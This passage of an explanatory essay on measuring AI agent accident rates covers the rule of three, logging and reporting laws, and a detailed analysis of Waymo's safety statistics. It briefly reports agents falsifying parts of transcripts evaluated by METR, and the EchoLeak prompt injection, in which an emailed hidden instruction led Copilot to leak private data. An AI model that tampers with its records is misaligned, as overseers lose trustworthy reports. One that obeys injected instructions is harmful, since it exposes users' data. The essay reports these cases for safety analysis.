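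Exposure is a bigger obstacle because it should include every attack, and attackers do not disclose the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 1,500 to 2,500 firms were worth attacking, but breaches per firm would rise if criminals attacked more often, even with defences unchanged. They therefore rightly decline to classify the trend.

Agents have the same problem whenever someone attacks them. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private information by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. A proper rate would divide the number of successful thefts by the number of such emails that Copilot read. Microsoft could count the emails only if it could recognise them.

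### Logs and reporting duties

Finding the cause of an accident takes much more information than calculating a rate. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a complete log of the inputs and outputs of each part of the agent, records of changes to the model and its software, and details of the tools the agent used. In the EchoLeak case, investigators would need the malicious email, the model's written reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences to determine why Copilot followed the email's instructions.

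Such logs contain private information, so companies delete them. Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its rules. Some Anthropic and OpenAI customers have agreements under which the companies normally store nothing. Thirty days may be too short, since incidents in Abraham and colleagues' data on self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to be reported. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that can spend money or handle other sensitive matters.

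Exposure data is easier to preserve. A developer could delete the text of every run after 30 days but keep the monthly totals of runs, actions and changes forever, with little risk to anyone's privacy.

Unlike boilers, agents can also interfere with their own records. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If this became common, the reporting propensity would depend partly on how the agents under investigation behave.

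New laws will produce more accident reports but not necessarily exposure figures. According to a summary by Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. These reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. They don't require publication either. The summary includes no requirement to report how much people used the system.

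The best legal basis for asking for counts of runs and changes is probably a separate part of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. A code of practice sets similar expectations for the most powerful general-purpose models. Both involve collecting and analysing relevant data, but neither specifies a method, so regulators could ask for these counts.

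Insurers also have reason to want such counts, because they need an accident rate to set a price. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for AI-related claims. Developers that want insurance may therefore have to disclose usage before any law requires it. Even a little disclosure can help. The estimate for self-harm conversations was possible largely because OpenAI had published one percentage with a clear denominator, weekly active users.

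## How much use, and how steep a decline, AI agents would need

Suppose a developer published the number of runs its agents made each month and reported no serious accidents. The accident rate could still be above zero, because this record would rule out only rates so high that an accident would almost certainly have happened by then.

### The rule of three

If accidents happen independently at a rate λ per run, the Poisson model gives a chance of exp(−λn) that n runs pass without one. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this chance is 5%:

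exp(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without an accident, the rate is unlikely to be above 3 in 1,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one accident more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One accident in n runs raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The same reasoning applies to self-driving cars, the AI systems with the best exposure data. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the policy institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

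This distance, 275 million miles, is a minimum, and only a fleet much safer than human drivers would be likely to cover it without a death. The chance would be 5% for a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers, 22% for one with half their death rate, and 74% for one with a tenth of it.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
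| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet can measure its injury rate long before its death rate because precision depends on the number of events, not the miles driven. Estimating any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet accumulates 96 injuries in about a seventieth of the distance needed for 96 deaths.

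A large improvement is easier to detect than a small one. After 580 million miles, a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of showing that it was safer.

### What Waymo's miles have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 self-driving cars that had covered about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It accumulated those miles by running a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after release. Kalra and Paddock had expected this because they thought it impossible to drive the necessary distance before release.

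Waymo still can't show that its death rate is below the human one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to a Tucson news report, *Data* (2026). One death raises the distance needed to show a lower rate from 275 to 435 million miles. Even if this was the only death, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.01 to 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate.

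The comparison is also unfair to Waymo. The national rate divides all deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while Waymo's count includes any death in a crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it.

Waymo's percentages imply about 183 crashes with a reported injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the human figure is exact, that is a reduction of 82%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 99%.

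The estimate for injuries has barely changed as the miles have accumulated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports the result of the first large comparison, which Kusano and colleagues made at 7.1 million miles. The later rows come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025), an undated update from Waymo, the company's June report (Waymo (2026)) and its current figures.

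| Driverless miles | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with a serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% | – |
| Nearly 100 million (to mid-2025) | 80% | 91% |
| About 170 million (to December 2025) | 82% | 92% |
| Over 220 million (to March 2026) | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 82% | 95% |

The apparent steady progress in the last column is based on few crashes, since the last three rows all imply about three serious ones. The percentage rose because Waymo drove another 100 million miles without recording a fourth. At the earlier rate, the chance of that was about one in six. Waymo also marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report, so the recent count may rise.

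The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, when 404 were expected, and 2 involving only its own car, when 72 were expected. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, when 169 were expected. These are now almost half of its injury crashes, so further progress depends heavily on preventing them.

### Which human drivers?

All these reductions depend on the human rate, which is harder to establish than Waymo's. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, but human drivers don't report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to one federal estimate. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for this underreporting, using a national estimate that may not fit the cities where it operates.

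Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have told the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes that serious per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, almost exactly the figure Waymo itself gives.

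The two analyses agree much less when compared city by city. The IIHS results come from ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes | IIHS: crashes a driver would report |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

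Injury crashes differ from reportable crashes, and IIHS warns that its Austin sample is small. But part of the gap in San Francisco may come from Waymo's baseline. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where it drives most, which gives San Francisco a baseline of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. With the Los Angeles baseline, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 73% instead of 90%. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since busy streets are more dangerous, but the estimated reduction depends heavily on its accuracy.

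The average driver may also be too easy a standard. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures Kalra and Paddock cite, and many people drive old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). New cars therefore explain little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder because nobody records their mileage.

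Empty cars could also make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of its miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But the rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated was also 82% lower, and the rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was 93% lower. Neither rate depends much on whether anyone is in the Waymo, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction.

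Waymo's advantage on city streets is therefore well established, although its exact size is not. An advantage on other roads is not well established. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's human baseline leaves out freeways.

### One in a million runs, one in a billion

To show that an agent has a serious accident in at most one run in a million, a developer needs 3 million runs without one. Showing a limit of one in a billion takes 3 billion accident-free runs. How long this takes depends on how much people use the agent.

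| Runs a day | To show one in a million | To show one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 8,000 years |
| 1 million | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100 million | 43 minutes | 30 days |

A widely used agent could pass the first test within days, while an agent for a specialised job in a few hospitals might never pass it. Measuring an accident rate to within 20% would take about 96 accidents, which means about 96 million runs if the rate is one per million, or 96 billion if it is one per billion.

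These totals assume that someone notices and reports every accident. If each accident has only a one-in-ten chance of being reported, the bound becomes 30/n and the developer needs ten times as many runs. A car crash is hard to miss, but an agent that puts a wrong figure in a company's accounts may cause a loss that nobody traces back to it.

### The decline needed

The break-even decline for agents depends on how fast their use grows, which is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues write that for most types of AI harm, data on deployment and use either don't exist or aren't public. The table therefore uses assumed growth. Its last column shows how long the same fall would take at roughly 7% a year, the rate at which the risk of dying on an airline flight has declined.

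| Yearly growth in use | g | Fall in the accident rate needed each year | Rate must halve every | Time for the same fall at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41% | 33% | 21 months | 6 years |
| 2-fold | 69% | 50% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 110% | 67% | 7.6 months | 16 years |
| 10-fold | 230% | 90% | 3.6 months | 33 years |

If use doubled every year and the accident rate fell only as fast as it did for airlines, there would be about 23 times as many accidents after five years. The steepest decline among the historical series, at least 19.5% a year for jets in the 1960s, would offset growth in use of only about 22% a year. To keep accidents from rising while use doubled every year, agents would need a much steeper decline than any in the historical series.

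That conclusion is weaker if safety improves with use rather than with calendar time, because fast growth then speeds up the decline in the accident rate. With a learning exponent of 0.6, near the low end of the estimates for steamboats, tenfold annual growth in use would cut the accident rate by 75% a year. Accidents would still increase 2.5-fold each year, compared with more than ninefold if the rate fell by 7% a year.

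Waymo's record is a small test of this. In the four cities it had reported on by the end of 2025, Waymo drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, up from 71 to 76 million in the previous six months. At that pace, its mileage would grow by roughly 50% to 70% a year. In Phoenix, the figures imply about 40 injury crashes in the first 68.6 million miles and 12 in the next 23.5 million, or 0.58 and 0.51 per million. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Waymo's injury crash rate has stayed near 80% below that of human drivers since the first study. Waymo seems to have started with a low injury rate that has changed little, so its injury crashes increase almost as fast as its miles.

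*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes of all kinds involving Waymo's robotaxis in Los Angeles have tripled, even though the rate per mile fell. Most of the crashes were minor.

A technology can reduce harm overall even if its accident rate falls too slowly to offset its growing use. If a Waymo replaces a human-driven car whose injury rate is five times as high, injuries on the road fall even as Waymo's own total rises. Agents also take over work in which people make mistakes, but nobody has measured the human error rate for most of that work. Without that rate, we can't tell from a rising number of agent accidents whether people are better or worse off.

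### Why users and revenue mislead

Companies are more willing to publish user counts and revenue than the number of agent runs. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, a continuously compounded rate of 94% a year. If agent use had grown at the same pace, the accident rate would have had to fall by 61% a year to keep the number of accidents from rising. But the number of users doesn't reflect changes in how much each person delegates.

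Suppose the number of users doubles in a year, each user starts three times as many runs, and each run takes twice as many actions. The number of actions then grows twelvefold. If the accident rate per action halves, accidents increase sixfold, but someone who measures exposure by users will conclude that the developer has reached break-even.

Another problem with counting customers is that the count reaches a ceiling. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest American companies use software to track job applicants. That figure can hardly grow, but the share of hiring decisions that AI influences could still multiply, and nobody knows how many decisions it influences now.

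Revenue depends on prices as well as use. If a developer halves its price per token and its revenue doubles, its customers are using four times as many tokens. Under a flat subscription, a customer can run ten times as many agents without paying more. Counts of paid rides have a related problem. Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but nearly half of the miles driven for that service earned no fare. If the share of empty miles rises, exposure grows faster than paid rides.

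### Better records, faster repairs and cheaper tests

A decline of 50% or 90% a year would be more plausible if software improves in ways that trains and aircraft could not.

One reason to expect this is that software can record nearly everything it does. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, so engineers have far more small failures to learn from than railway inspectors did. News reports are a poor substitute for these records, even in the case of self-driving cars. When Abraham and colleagues divided press-reported incidents by test miles in California, they found no trend distinguishable from chance, partly because many of the incidents had happened outside the state.

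But a complete log does not guarantee a known accident rate. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which discloses its mileage voluntarily, because other companies don't have to disclose theirs. An agent's log also records its actions but not always their consequences. Unlike a car crash, the damage may not be discovered until weeks after the agent's run ends.

The second advantage is that a developer can repair every copy of an agent by changing one program, whereas airlines took decades to replace their older jets. Waymo's experience only partly supports this. In May 2026 one of its cars stopped for a police officer directing traffic, lost sight of him and rolled forward into another vehicle. Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished in early November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Six months from crash to complete repair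 would be very fast in aviation but is too slow for a technology whose accident rate has to halve every four months.

Some repairs also fail. In June Waymo recalled about 3,900 cars because some had driven into freeway work zones. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes. Waymo then restricted where its cars could go, but three days later another three entered closed lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Nobody was hurt. After California banned its cars from freeways, Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country. A developer can stop a system from doing a dangerous task almost immediately, but teaching it to do the task safely may take much longer.

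The ease of testing is probably the strongest argument for a faster decline. A developer can run an agent millions of times on simulated tasks, which no railway could do with trains, and can concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose a trap, such as a misleading instruction to delete a database, appears in one run in 10,000. If an agent meets the trap 300,000 times in tests without an accident, its risk in that situation is below one in 100,000, and the risk from that trap in ordinary use is below one in a billion runs. Meeting the trap that many times in ordinary use would take 3 billion runs.

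Such tests work only for traps the testers have thought of, and only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. They therefore give good evidence about repeated, familiar failures but little about new ones. Kalra and Paddock also recommend simulation and accelerated testing for cars, but they expect some uncertainty to remain until people use the technology.

### Replaced models, shared faults and wider permissions

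Most arguments against applying the historical pattern to AI agents concern the assumptions behind the rule of three, which treats all n runs as trials of the same system in the same conditions. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation, although he thinks their conclusion is right.

Developers replace AI models within months, and each replacement could change the accident rate. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If only those miles counted as evidence about its current software, and none had involved a death, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. An agent replaced every three months would need 33 million accident-free runs a day to show an accident rate of one in a billion before it was replaced.

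Starting from zero with each new model is too strict, since a new model usually shares much of its training and many of its safeguards with the old one. Replacing a model can also improve safety. The share of undesirable replies in OpenAI's self-harm evaluations apparently fell faster in 2025 than even tenfold yearly growth in use would require, though this was measured in tests of chatbots, not in agents in use. But a new model can just as easily be worse in some way that nobody has tested.

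A more serious problem is that copies of the same model tend to fail together. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction area, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА. Three human drivers might also follow each other into a closed lane, but they would not share the same software.

A large number of runs is less informative than it looks when agents share faults. Suppose that each day there is some chance that a bad update or a new type of attack makes agents fail everywhere. After 100 days without such a failure, the 95% upper bound on that chance is about 3% a day, whether the agents made a thousand runs a day or a hundred million, because each day counts as one trial.

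The rule also puts an upper limit on how often accidents happen, but not on how large they are. After 3 million runs without an accident, the rate is probably below one per million runs. But if each accident involved 700 runs, as the Hugging Face break-in did, as many as 700 runs per million could still take part in one. Large joint failures are arguably easier to notice than scattered ones, and a single repair may prevent all of them from recurring, but this does not make the first one less likely.

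As people come to trust a technology, they also let it operate in new settings, where its earlier safety may not carry over. When Waymo expanded to Atlanta, it had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, 87% fewer than its human baseline, so its safety on city streets seems to have carried over. But when it expanded to freeways, its cars repeatedly entered work zones. Waymo had little warning of this from hundreds of millions of miles on other roads, and these failures don't appear in its injury rate because nobody was hurt.

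An agent that moves from drafting payments to making them is in a similar position. The developer can measure the accident rate separately for each permission and start with a few users, but the count for the new permission begins at zero.

Finally, the worst accident may be far worse than anything in the record. A boiler could kill only the people near it and an airliner mainly those on board, so past accidents gave a rough idea of how bad future ones could be. The damage from an agent that can copy itself, spend money or attack other computers has no such obvious limit. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and has not happened in a billion runs. The upper bound on its rate is 3 in a billion, so the expected cost could still be as high as $30 per run, which may be more than the run is worth. If the developer could reliably limit the damage from any accident to $10,000, the upper bound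 on the expected cost would be 0.003 cents per run with the same record.
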